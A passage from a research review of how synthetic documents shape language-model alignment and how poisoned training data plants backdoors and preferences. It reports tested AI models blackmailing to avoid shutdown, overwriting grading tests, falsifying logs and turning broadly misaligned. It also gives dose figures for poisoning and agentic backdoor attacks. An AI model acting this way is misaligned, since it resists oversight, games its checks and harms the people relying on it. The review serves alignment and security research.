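Mixing in unrelated text removed most of the bias. Minder, Dumas and colleagues held the number of synthetic documents at 40,000 and added 4,000 to 80,000 web documents. The smallest addition already reduced the traces substantially. With the largest, amplifying the difference had almost no effect on what the models wrote. Belief in the false facts also weakened in Llama 3.2 1B, but it fell much less in the Qwen and Gemma models, even though the synthetic documents' share of the data dropped from 100% to a third. For belief in those two models, the number of synthetic documents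 seems to have mattered more than their share, at least over this range.

Slocum and colleagues had a related problem with models bringing up the implanted fact in unrelated conversations. They reduced it by mixing in an equal number of web documents and putting a short tag before each synthetic one. The models learned to raise the subject mainly when the tag was present, and their belief in the facts stayed strong.

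Given these results, part of the response at the 100% dose in the series on AI users may come from a fixation on the subject, because the training data contained no ordinary text. At 1%, there was 99 times as much ordinary text as antisocial text. The model trained on stories of bad luck clearly developed something like this fixation. When Kumar and colleagues put it in the fishery and asked how much it would catch, it often produced a long story of misfortune without giving a number.

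## Document training on company models

Few of the open models in these experiments went through the long post-training that commercial assistants receive. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have tested document training on their own models, with conflicting results. Anthropic reports large improvements in alignment. OpenAI used a similar amount of text and found no consistent effect on how its model behaved as an agent. Google DeepMind's documents helped on most of its tests, but only after weeks of failed attempts.

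### An early test with documents about cheating

Anthropic first tried this with reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues generated 150 million tokens of documents claiming that Claude always reward hacks, and 92 million claiming that it never does. The documents discussed the behaviour but contained no examples of it. The researchers trained each model on its set three times.

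Training on the first set raised the rate of reward hacking in a small Claude base model from 4.1% to 7.2%, and training on the second lowered it to 2.9%. Most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens, before the model had finished one pass through either set.

Realistic post-training then removed nearly all of the increase in the worst behaviour, such as overwriting the tests that grade a program. Milder effects sometimes survived in much weaker form. In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded all the models for cheating after ordinary chat training had made them look alike. The models trained on documents stating that Claude cheats began to reason about maximizing reward much more often than the others. The documents evidently had a lasting effect that the test after chat training could not detect.

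### Stories and constitution documents

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) starts from Anthropic's finding that its released Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer in tests to avoid being shut down. The models' safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, and the researchers suspected that in unfamiliar situations the models fell back on what pretraining had taught them about AIs in dramatic stories. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

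If that diagnosis is right, changing a model's general predictions about how AIs behave should help. The researchers used a base model to generate 14 million tokens of stories about an AI that acts in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. None of the stories specifically targeted blackmail or the other test scenarios. A base model trained on the stories and then on a generic set of chats misbehaved significantly less often than one trained only on the chats. The set of stories was about the same size as Kumar and colleagues' full antisocial corpus.

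Larger collections worked better. A mix of documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. When the researchers compared corpora of different sizes, the rate was still falling at 350 million tokens. In that work, a corpus of more than 300 million tokens reduced it from over 60% to 25%. In at least one of the comparisons, the smaller corpora were not random subsets of the larger ones, so content varied a little along with size, but Kutasov and colleagues don't expect this to have mattered much.

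The researchers also wrote roughly 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) in which an AI shows what they call good mental health, for instance by setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. Adding these to the existing documents reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers are not sure the psychological theme was responsible, and think any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have worked as well.

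The benefit lasted through reinforcement learning. The researchers gave four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had trained on constitution documents, the same further training on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. The three versions trained on the documents started out better aligned than the fourth and stayed ahead. This was a favourable test of persistence, because the later training encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the documents.

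Kutasov and colleagues also converted each document into a question and answer and trained separate models on those. The documents taught the constitution's contents clearly better, but the difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. The researchers suspect that models are used to learning facts from documents, while a chat in which the assistant states unfamiliar facts could teach the model that the assistant makes things up.

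### How 3 million tokens matched 85 million

The same researchers also ran experiments with chats, which show that token count alone can be a poor predictor of how training affects a model. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios very similar to the tests, with an assistant that could do something unethical but never does. Later they tried chats in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The table shows the average misalignment rate across three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

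| Training data | Tokens | Misalignment rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Test-like scenarios, ordinary answers | 30 million | 15 |
| Test-like scenarios, answers with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3 |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1 |
| Advice on users' ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1 |

The second and third rows differ mainly in the answers. For the third row, the researchers added instructions to the prompt that encouraged the model to think about its values, collected its answers, and deleted the instructions before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets. But in one published answer written without the instructions, the model mostly discusses a damaged propeller and competing priorities, and dismisses sabotage in a sentence or two. Training on such answers teaches a model little about why it should refuse.

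The advice chats consist mostly of reasons. They are less like the tests, so a model trained on them can't do well by learning to recognize a familiar trap. That model scored better on a broader automated assessment of alignment than both models trained on test-like scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that was trained on test-like scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

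The 28-fold difference in tokens compares two amounts that the researchers happened to test, and neither is known to be the smallest that would work. It therefore doesn't show how many tokens of one kind of data would have the same effect as a given number of the other. Both models also scored about 1%, where the test can hardly distinguish them.

One editing step also accounts for much of the effect. The researchers had Claude rewrite every answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without this step, the advice chats left the misalignment rate at 19%, compared with 3% for test-like scenarios whose answers had gone through a comparable first stage. So giving the user an ethical dilemma isn't enough to make the data efficient. The content of the answers changed the result far more than tripling the amount of text did.

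### Documents that settle what examples mean

Documents can also affect what a model learns from examples it sees later. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about a model spec, a developer's description of how a model should behave, and then on example conversations.

An assistant that prefers cream cheese to Brie could do so because it likes affordable things, because it likes American things, or simply because of its taste in cheese. The researchers wrote one spec that explained the preference by affordability and another that explained it by American values. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec, and trained both copies on the same cheese conversations. The copy trained on the affordability spec then tended to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American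 positions on political questions.

The effect might not depend on the cheese at all, because documents full of praise for America could make a model more pro-American without any examples. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, separated the two possibilities in a reproduction with six open models. For a trait score *T*, they calculated

*T*(documents and cheese) − *T*(cheese only) − *T*(documents only) + *T*(neither).

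The result is positive if the documents have a larger effect when the cheese conversations follow. Baines and colleagues calculated it for both values in each model. Of the twelve results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama showed the effect only for American values, and Mistral Nemo only for affordability. The cheese example seems less reliable than it first looked, though Baines and colleagues trained only one seed per condition and had to reconstruct some of the data.

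Li, Wichers and colleagues wrote a spec about self-preservation that explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They tested models as company email agents that discover they may be replaced and can leak secrets or endanger an employee. Training on documents and then on example conversations reduced the misalignment rate from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Finetuning without the documents, on conversations that included the assistant's written reasoning, reduced it to 48% and 14%, respectively.

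When Baines and colleagues retested the released models, they got 3% with documents and 48% without for Qwen2.5, and 11% with and 14% without for Qwen3. The documents made a large difference in Qwen2.5 but added little in Qwen3, where the conversations had already produced most of the change.

Both the rules in the documents and the explanations of them affected the model's behavior. Li, Wichers and colleagues compared a spec that only stated five rules with one that also explained the values behind them, keeping the number of training tokens equal. Qwen2.5 misused its policies to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases with the rules alone and in 2% with the explanations added. With a third spec, which used the extra length for more detailed rules instead, the rate was 12%.

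### More examples or more documents

Li, Wichers and colleagues also varied the number of example conversations from 1,250 to 80,000, while keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. Models trained on the documents did better at every number of examples. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about one-fortieth as many examples to get similar results. Qwen3 needed about one-sixtieth as many when the examples had no written reasoning, and about one-tenth as many when they did. With enough examples that included reasoning, Qwen3 reached almost zero misalignment whether or not it had trained on the documents.

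This series kept the amount of document text constant, so it measures how far documents can replace examples but not how the effect grows with more document text. In a separate experiment, Baines and colleagues varied the amount from 1 million to 1 billion tokens in base models with 4 billion to 110 billion parameters.

The experiment was set in an invented world where an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, and another described dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. All the models then trained on 8,192 examples in which both principles lead to the same choice, and were tested on cases where the principles conflict. With 190 million tokens of documents, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if trained on the charter documents, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if trained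 on the other set.

In models with 12 billion parameters or more, preferences generally became stronger as the number of document tokens rose, but the trend was weak. The 4-billion-parameter model's preferences did not shift at any dose, up to 50 million tokens. These counts include repeats, since each model trained on its documents four times. The 190 million tokens came from about 47,500 different documents.

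A small share of contrary examples could undo much of this training's effect. When the researchers changed 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) to favour the cheapest crew, the charter-trained model followed the charter only 13% of the time. The opposite change reduced the profit-trained model's preference for the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%. Only one combination of model and dose showed significant resistance to such examples.

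Documents may set a default for cases the examples don't settle, while a contrary example directly shows the model what to do. The contaminated model described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as the uncontaminated one, so interviewing it would not have revealed the change in its decisions.

The self-preservation documents gave more protection. When 2% of the examples opposed the spec, the misalignment rate of Qwen2.5 rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% for a model without documents. At 20% opposing examples, the model with documents was as misaligned as the original. Qwen3 did not reach that point until 80%. How much opposing data the documents can counteract depends on the model and the value being taught, and perhaps on how much the spec explains.

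### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

OpenAI tested Tice and colleagues' documents on a model the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models. After standard pretraining, one copy trained on 340 million tokens of documents about well-behaved AI, a second on 340 million tokens about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither. OpenAI did not mix other text into either set of documents. All three copies then went through reasoning training on mathematics, coding and question answering, with no safety training.

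The three models ranked in the expected order on the multiple-choice questions that came with the documents. They scored much better overall than Tice and colleagues' models, and the gaps between their scores were smaller. The gaps were smaller still on the textbook questions, which had no matching documents.

The order did not hold in seven chat tests, which included tests of deception in real ChatGPT conversations and compliance with OpenAI's model spec. The two document-trained models got similar scores in five of them. The model trained on documents about good AI did better in a blackmail scenario, and the model trained on documents about bad AI did better in a test of concern for human well-being in difficult decisions.

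More strangely, both document-trained models did at least as well as the untreated one in every chat test, and substantially better in those two tests. OpenAI suggests that training on any kind of text about alignment may make the subject more prominent to a model and help it learn good behaviour from later training. Tice and colleagues' model trained on misaligned text was also better aligned after post-training than their model trained on unfiltered data.

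The training documents made no consistent difference in agent tasks. OpenAI tested whether the models would secretly break rules or cheat on programming problems that have no honest solution. The model trained on documents about good AI did best in tests of colluding with another agent and falsifying logs, but worst in a test that involved checking long documents. Averaged over all the agent tests, the three models did not differ significantly.

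OpenAI's results conflict with Anthropic's less than these summaries suggest. Kutasov and colleagues report the blackmail test most often, and it is one of the two tests where documents clearly helped OpenAI's model. But OpenAI had only one model per condition, and with so many tests, we should expect a few differences in either direction by chance.

### Gemini 3 Flash

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports an attempt to reproduce these methods in Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers trained it on forum threads, emails and research papers from a world in which Gemini has certain good traits, and then on chats in which it shows them. Each chat was a single question and answer, so the researchers chose tests that looked different from the chats. In one, the model played a therapist whose client tried over many turns to get it to confirm a delusion.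 Other tests put it under pressure as an agent, or had a second model try for five turns to make it violate a trait.

Training on chats helped in all the alignment tests, and training on documents helped in most, often adding to the effect of the chats. The documents were much better than chats alone at teaching the model to name the traits when asked about important values. Early versions could already do this but did not yet reliably show the traits in conversation.

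A recall test could therefore make an amount of training documents look sufficient to change a model's dispositions when it is not. Recall of the constitution correlated strongly with lower blackmail rates in Anthropic's models, so it is a useful signal. But the trading experiment produced a model that could endorse a rule it mostly did not follow.

Getting the documents to work took weeks, and many attempts severely damaged the model's abilities. Google DeepMind suspects that part of the problem was starting from a model that already had chat training, because the documents wiped out some of what it had learned. The damage also made the measurements harder to interpret, since a model that can no longer use a tool can look as if it is refusing to misuse it.

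Patterns repeated across the data also caused problems. In many of the early documents, a character criticized something Gemini had done and then realized that Gemini was right. In an early set of chats meant to teach good judgment about when to act, the assistant asked for clarification so often that the trained model asked for it even in response to "What is 1+1?" If every example shows a trait, a model can predict the examples well by always showing it, including where it doesn't belong. More text with the same flaw would make this worse. The researchers changed many things before the documents worked and did not test most of the changes separately.

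### Why OpenAI and Anthropic got different results

A shortage of training text seems unlikely to be the main reason, although OpenAI raises the possibility that 340 million tokens was too few. Anthropic got a large fall in blackmail with a similar number of tokens, and a significant improvement with 14 million. Tice and colleagues also found that base models usually reached their final misalignment rates relatively early in midtraining. And 340 million tokens was enough to make OpenAI's models score differently on the multiple-choice questions, even after reasoning training. Agent tasks might need more text than multiple-choice questions do, but the documents should still have moved the agent scores in the right direction.

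The narrowness of the documents may be a better explanation. Tice and colleagues had generated them from the multiple-choice questions, and a commenter discussing the results on LessWrong had already guessed that much of the effect came from the similarity between the documents and the questions. Anthropic's documents instead explored the constitution from many angles and included critical and neutral opinions of it. In OpenAI's tests, the effect gradually faded from matching questions to textbook questions to chats and agents, as would be expected if the learning was narrow.

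The companies also differed in how they trained their models after the documents. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, and its mathematics and coding tasks did not require the values the documents described. Anthropic followed its documents with chats that included some safety data and, in one experiment, with reinforcement learning on harmlessness. Minder and colleagues' early reflections likewise had little visible effect on the model's responses to dilemmas until post-training matched the reflections.

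The type of later training may matter even when its content stays the same. Baines and colleagues taught the trading task to a Gemma 4 model in two ways, using only cases where charter and profit agree. After finetuning on examples, the charter documents made a difference of 34 points. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points. When the model reasoned in writing, it often used ideas from the charter to narrow the options, sometimes quoting it word for word, but still picked the cheapest crew.

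Test awareness is harder to assess. A model trained on many documents about AIs facing ethical dilemmas may be better at recognizing a dilemma as a test, and may behave well for that reason. This could explain why documents about bad AI improved OpenAI's chat scores, and it could also inflate Anthropic's results. Anthropic's models finished pretraining before the company published the blackmail scenario, so their pretraining data could not have included it, but they may still have recognized the scenario as a test. OpenAI says future work should control for test awareness.

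Narrow documents and unrelated later training are the explanations that best fit the evidence, but the two experiments differed in both, as well as in the models. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train one model on Anthropic's constitution documents and another on the same number of tokens from Tice and colleagues' documents, then give both models OpenAI's reasoning training. If the constitution documents improved agent behaviour, the content of the documents would be the main cause. If neither set of documents did, later training would be the likelier explanation.

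### Could synthetic documents backfire?

All these methods rely on text that a language model wrote to influence another model. The essay *Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that this may work in moderately capable models but go wrong in stronger ones. Language models are good at guessing where a text came from, and a synthetic story about a kind AI, unlike a famous novel, is never mentioned elsewhere in the corpus. A capable model might therefore represent such documents as fabrications, separately from its beliefs about the world.

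The essay then compares the model to a child whose parents teach it a false picture of the world because they think the truth is dangerous. When the child finds out, it resents them and rebels. A model that noticed millions of artificial documents in its training data might see the child's situation as similar to its own, because it would also have read real discussions of how people plan to control AI. A persona built on that resentment would be prone to deceiving its developers. The essay presents this argument as speculative and favors honest training data, such as a constitution that states principles without altering the model's beliefs about the world.

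A commenter on LessWrong objected that there is no empirical evidence for such resentment, and that a model with a good starting character seems less likely to resent its training than one that has safety training imposed on it later. The commenter also pointed out that developers can tell the model that the stories are synthetic and what they are for, which the author supported. Telling the model may not make the training much less effective, since Slocum and colleagues found that even labelling documents as false weakened belief only in the most absurd claims.

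The same reply cited Slocum and colleagues' finding that the apparent reliability of a source hardly matters. Another of their results is more relevant to the argument: when asked, Llama 3.3 70B rated many of the documents as highly synthetic, yet training on them still changed its beliefs. At least in that model, being able to recognize a fabricated document did not stop it from learning the content.

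The author answered that, in the same research, implanted beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge of the world were brittle and looked different from genuine knowledge in the model's internal activity. A larger model with a more coherent picture of the world might treat text about well-behaved AI the same way. That research also used only about 20 million tokens per belief, whereas Tice and colleagues' whole collection has 11 billion.

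In the discussion of *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a second critic doubted that a model could act on the discovery. The critic argued that the model would have to understand its own situation while it was still reading the documents, or recall them in detail much later. By then it would have read synthetic text made for many other purposes, and it would have no obvious reason to single out the stories about AI. The author replied that the model need not understand anything at the time. It could store real and synthetic text differently during pretraining, and the persona that emerges in post-training could draw on that difference when it reasons about how it was made.

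In the comments on *Model Spec Midtraining*, one reader wanted models to learn the spec before they have any sense of identity, so that they take it as a description of themselves and not as a role their developers want them to play. A co-author said that this is the default order, although the Qwen experiments on self-preservation started from models that were already assistants. The co-author accepted that a sufficiently capable model might later work out that some of the documents were synthetic, and suggested making them more realistic and varied.

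The company experiments have produced no reports of a resentful persona, and larger models have not so far been less responsive to documents. Belief in Slocum and colleagues' false facts did not weaken with model size, and in the trading experiment only the smallest model failed to respond. But the argument concerns models that understand their own training much better than these do, so these results cannot rule it out. A useful early warning would be if the same documents had less and less effect on the behaviour of increasingly capable models, or began to have the opposite effect, while the models could still recall what the documents said.

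## Planted harmful data and whether its number or its share matters

Anthropic and OpenAI trained models on hundreds of millions of tokens of documents, but did not test whether the same text would have had less effect in a larger corpus. Research has tested this more directly with data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful text where a developer is likely to collect it as training data. The attacker has to write more as corpora grow if the effect depends on the text's share of the corpus, but not if it depends on the number of documents. The same would presumably apply to a developer's own documents about good behaviour, so if the number is what matters, a fixed set might be enough at any scale.

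### The same 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a computing budget. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and corpus size, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They repeated each setup with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

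The researchers planted a simple behaviour, writing gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured it by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. They had the models continue 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, even though the documents' share of the training tokens fell from 0.0035% for the smallest model to 0.00016% for the largest. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

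The models also learned the behaviour at similar points in training. At any given point, such as halfway through, they had all read the same number of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text. With 500 poisoned documents, the results for all model sizes overlapped throughout training.

Model size and corpus size rose together in most of these comparisons. A larger model may need fewer examples to learn something, which could have cancelled out any effect of diluting the planted examples in more clean text. The runs with half and double the usual data separate the two factors by varying the amount of clean text while holding model size fixed. The attack worked equally well in these runs, but they cover only a fourfold range.

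### Other behaviours and other schedules

Souly and colleagues also tested a trigger meant to make the model switch from English to German. They resumed pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from its halfway point. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5% by changing both the number of batches that contained poisoned texts and the number of poisoned texts in each of those batches. Across this range, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned texts the model had read so far.

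In these runs, packing more poisoned texts into a batch made each one less effective. In an extreme version, the researchers trained only on poisoned batches, starting after 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 batches of clean text. The model learned the switch after about four poisoned batches each time, so the amount of earlier clean training made little difference. But four batches hold about 4,100 texts, far more than 250. The two figures are not directly comparable because the behaviours differ, but the required number clearly isn't the same for every behaviour and schedule.

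In the finetuning experiments, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. When they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, the attack needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to exceed an 80% success rate, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

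They fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 Turbo results, in which *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* the number of poisoned examples:

success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*β*)

Increasing the number of examples from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the *β* needed for any given success rate by only about five. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same data. The learning rate mattered much more than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples in total, reducing the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

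The order of the training data also mattered. Twenty poisoned examples were enough to plant the Llama backdoor at the start of finetuning but not at the end, after the model had trained on harmless examples. The researchers have no good explanation for this, but they suggest that the harmless training somehow made the behaviour harder to learn without fully erasing it in models that had already learned it.

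### How long the effect lasts

A backdoor can fade if training continues on clean text. Souly and colleagues saw this happen slowly to a German backdoor in several Pythia models, which they trained for at least 1,700 more steps. The models lost the behaviour at different speeds, depending on how the poisoned texts had been spaced. One model lost it faster than another at first but had the higher success rate after 3,000 steps. All the models had success rates of nearly 100% before the clean training, so a test at that point would have missed these differences. The researchers compared only three schedules and did not draw a general rule.

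Training directly against the behaviour removed it much faster. The Pythia backdoor almost disappeared after 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. In ordinary post-training, developers have no reason to target a backdoor so precisely, because they don't know it exists.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a more realistic training sequence. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean example conversations, preference pairs and reinforcement learning to turn them into agents that operate a computer. The planted behaviour was to run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared.

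Poisoning 0.1% of the training text, about 100 million tokens, had a lasting effect. With the more effective of two triggers, the agents ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 13% of prompts for the smallest model, 52% for the middle one and 93% for the largest. The other trigger worked on only 2% to 11% of prompts. In the largest model, some effect remained at a share of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens. All three models trained on the same amount of text, so neither the number nor the share of poisoned documents explains why the larger ones responded more. It also means the experiment can't show whether a fixed number of documents would still plant this behaviour in a model trained on a larger corpus.

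### From a trigger to an ordinary preference

Souly and colleagues' finetuned Llama models still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent, so by the usual tests their dispositions had hardly changed. A trigger phrase is rare, so almost no other training text affects how the model responds to it. A disposition has to show in responses to ordinary prompts, and a great deal of other training text usually affects those responses. It is therefore not obvious that a constant number of documents would also shift a disposition.

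Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of effect in an earlier study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. Three of their attacks used a trigger. The fourth had no trigger and was meant to change the model's preferences for every user. It covered 50 comparisons between products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 false factual comparisons, such as Mont Blanc being taller than Everest. Each comparison had about a million poisoned tokens on average.

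After post-training, the poisoned models favoured the planted side more often than clean models did on questions they had not seen in training, for both products and facts. Two of the triggered behaviours, writing gibberish and repeating the prompt, also persisted, but compliance with harmful requests did not.

Zhang and colleagues tried smaller doses only for the gibberish attack, which still worked at 0.001%. Their results show that 0.1% is enough to shift a preference, but not whether a smaller dose would also work. They also used the same corpus size for every model, so they could not separate the effect of the number of planted tokens from the effect of their share.

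### A preference measured at three doses

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on ordinary web text plus short texts that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. The planted texts made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They then measured how often a model, without a trigger in the prompt, gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the promoted company than to the same answer with the names swapped. Models trained without the planted texts did so slightly more than half the time.

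The researchers trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same share meant 20 times as many planted tokens for the largest model as for the smallest. Some models therefore received similar numbers of planted tokens at shares that differed tenfold. The table pairs these models and gives each one's rise over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points.

| Planted tokens (approximate) | Parameters | Share | Rise, base model | Rise after finetuning |
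|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 280,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | 16.0 | 5.3 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 | 2.7 |
| 6 million | 150 million | 0.1% | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 18.7 | 3.3 |

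In three of the four pairs, the base models' responses were within two points of each other. So the number of planted tokens predicts the size of the shift quite well, and the share adds little to the prediction. The response levelled off at around 20 points after a few million tokens. Among results for preferences that show without a trigger, this is the closest so far to Souly and colleagues' finding. It has the same weakness as theirs, because the model with the smaller share was always the larger one and may have learned more from each token.

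Most of the shift disappeared after finetuning on clean conversations, especially in the larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of its shift at the highest dose, and the two largest kept less than 15%. The two largest kept only 0.9 and 2.6 points even when the planted text made up 0.1% of their data, so a lower share doesn't explain why they kept less. These small effects don't rise steadily with the dose and may be noise.

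Hu and colleagues' triggered behaviour grew stronger with model size and survived post-training. One possible reason for the difference is that ordinary conversations never contain the trigger, but do train the model to answer questions and make comparisons. This doesn't explain why Zhang and colleagues found lasting preferences in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues used different finetuning data from Graf and colleagues, and presented their planted comparisons in several conversation formats. Graf and colleagues used only 40 short texts for each pair of companies, so even 260,000 tokens meant repeating each text roughly a hundred times.

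A preference between car makers also differs somewhat from a value. The clean models were nearly indifferent between the companies, and the test questions closely resembled the planted ones. Slocum and colleagues needed far more text to plant false facts that were implausible to the model, and a corpus may contain much text that contradicts a planted value.

Evidence on false claims is similarly mixed. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, describes work by Alber and colleagues in which medical misinformation making up 0.001% of the training data increased harmful completions by 4.8%. *Layer of Truth* (2025) found existing models much less sensitive when they continued pretraining on false facts. The models preferred the false answer 5% to 9% of the time at a poison ratio of 0.1, and 27% to 33% at a ratio of 0.5. The rate passed 55% only at ratios of 0.9 and above.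 Models tended to hold their original answer for a long time and then switch abruptly, so a dose just below the threshold could appear to have no effect.

### Broad misbehaviour from narrow examples

Emergent misalignment is the evidence that comes closest to showing a change in values. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after finetuning GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an insecure answer. The user never asked for insecure code, and the assistant never mentioned the flaws. The finetuned model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

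Unlike a backdoor, this misbehaviour appeared in response to ordinary questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. It also went well beyond anything in the training examples, which the preference for Citroën did not. A small amount of narrow data can therefore change how a model behaves across many situations, at least when the model trains on it last.

In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced emergent misalignment by training models on bad advice about subjects including health, law and car maintenance. They also found it in models without safety training, and after reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. A reward conveys far less information than a written answer, so the researchers suggest that training drew on something the model already represented.

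They looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature was most active on text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. These results are what the persona selection view would predict. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced similar features to stories about villains in pretraining text.

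### How many bad examples it takes

Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in datasets of 6,000 examples to find out how much bad data a developer could tolerate. With subtly wrong health advice, broad misbehaviour appeared when 25% of the answers (about 1,500) were bad. With insecure code, it appeared at 75% (about 4,500). Because the total was fixed, the number and share of bad answers rose together, so we can't tell from this experiment which one made the difference.

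The model's internal activity changed at a much smaller share of bad examples than its behaviour did. When only 5% of the examples were bad, the toxic persona feature became substantially more active, although the misalignment score was still zero. A model can therefore score zero on a behavioural test after it has already begun to change internally.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, also finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, and varied the share of bad examples from 10% to 90%. Their plots show noticeable moral misalignment only when more than 75% of the advice on finance, health or law was wrong, and none at any share of bad code. They nevertheless conclude that safety drops dramatically at 10%, which is hard to reconcile with those plots. Lower shares of bad data did reduce the quality of answers within each subject, and the paper sometimes conflates this effect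 with moral misalignment.

The threshold also depends on the test questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 seemed almost unaffected, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. Both models often misbehaved when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the training data.

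| Insecure code in the mix | Prompt | GPT-4o misaligned | GPT-4.1 misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 90% | Ordinary | under 0.4% | under 2.1% |
| 20% | Resembles code training | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Resembles code training | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Some misbehaviour of this kind appeared with as little as 5% insecure code. For GPT-4o, increasing the share from 20% to 90% added less than three points. The benign conversations seem to have removed the effect on ordinary prompts, but the model had still learned to misbehave in contexts that looked like the bad data.

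The benign and harmful examples can even be of the same kind. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when told that the user was bored on a fishing trip.

It is also uncertain how easily emergent misalignment goes away. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated it with about 120 examples of secure code, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. But Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts resembling the code training data could still trigger misbehaviour after 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that both the misalignment and the apparent speed of recovery were highly sensitive to superficial properties of the training data. When the researchers evened out one such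 property without changing the data's meaning, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. So no single share of bad examples can serve as a general safety limit.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clean data can confine a behaviour to certain prompts, but it can also help a model learn the behaviour. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which a model did not learn the behaviour at all until they added clean examples.

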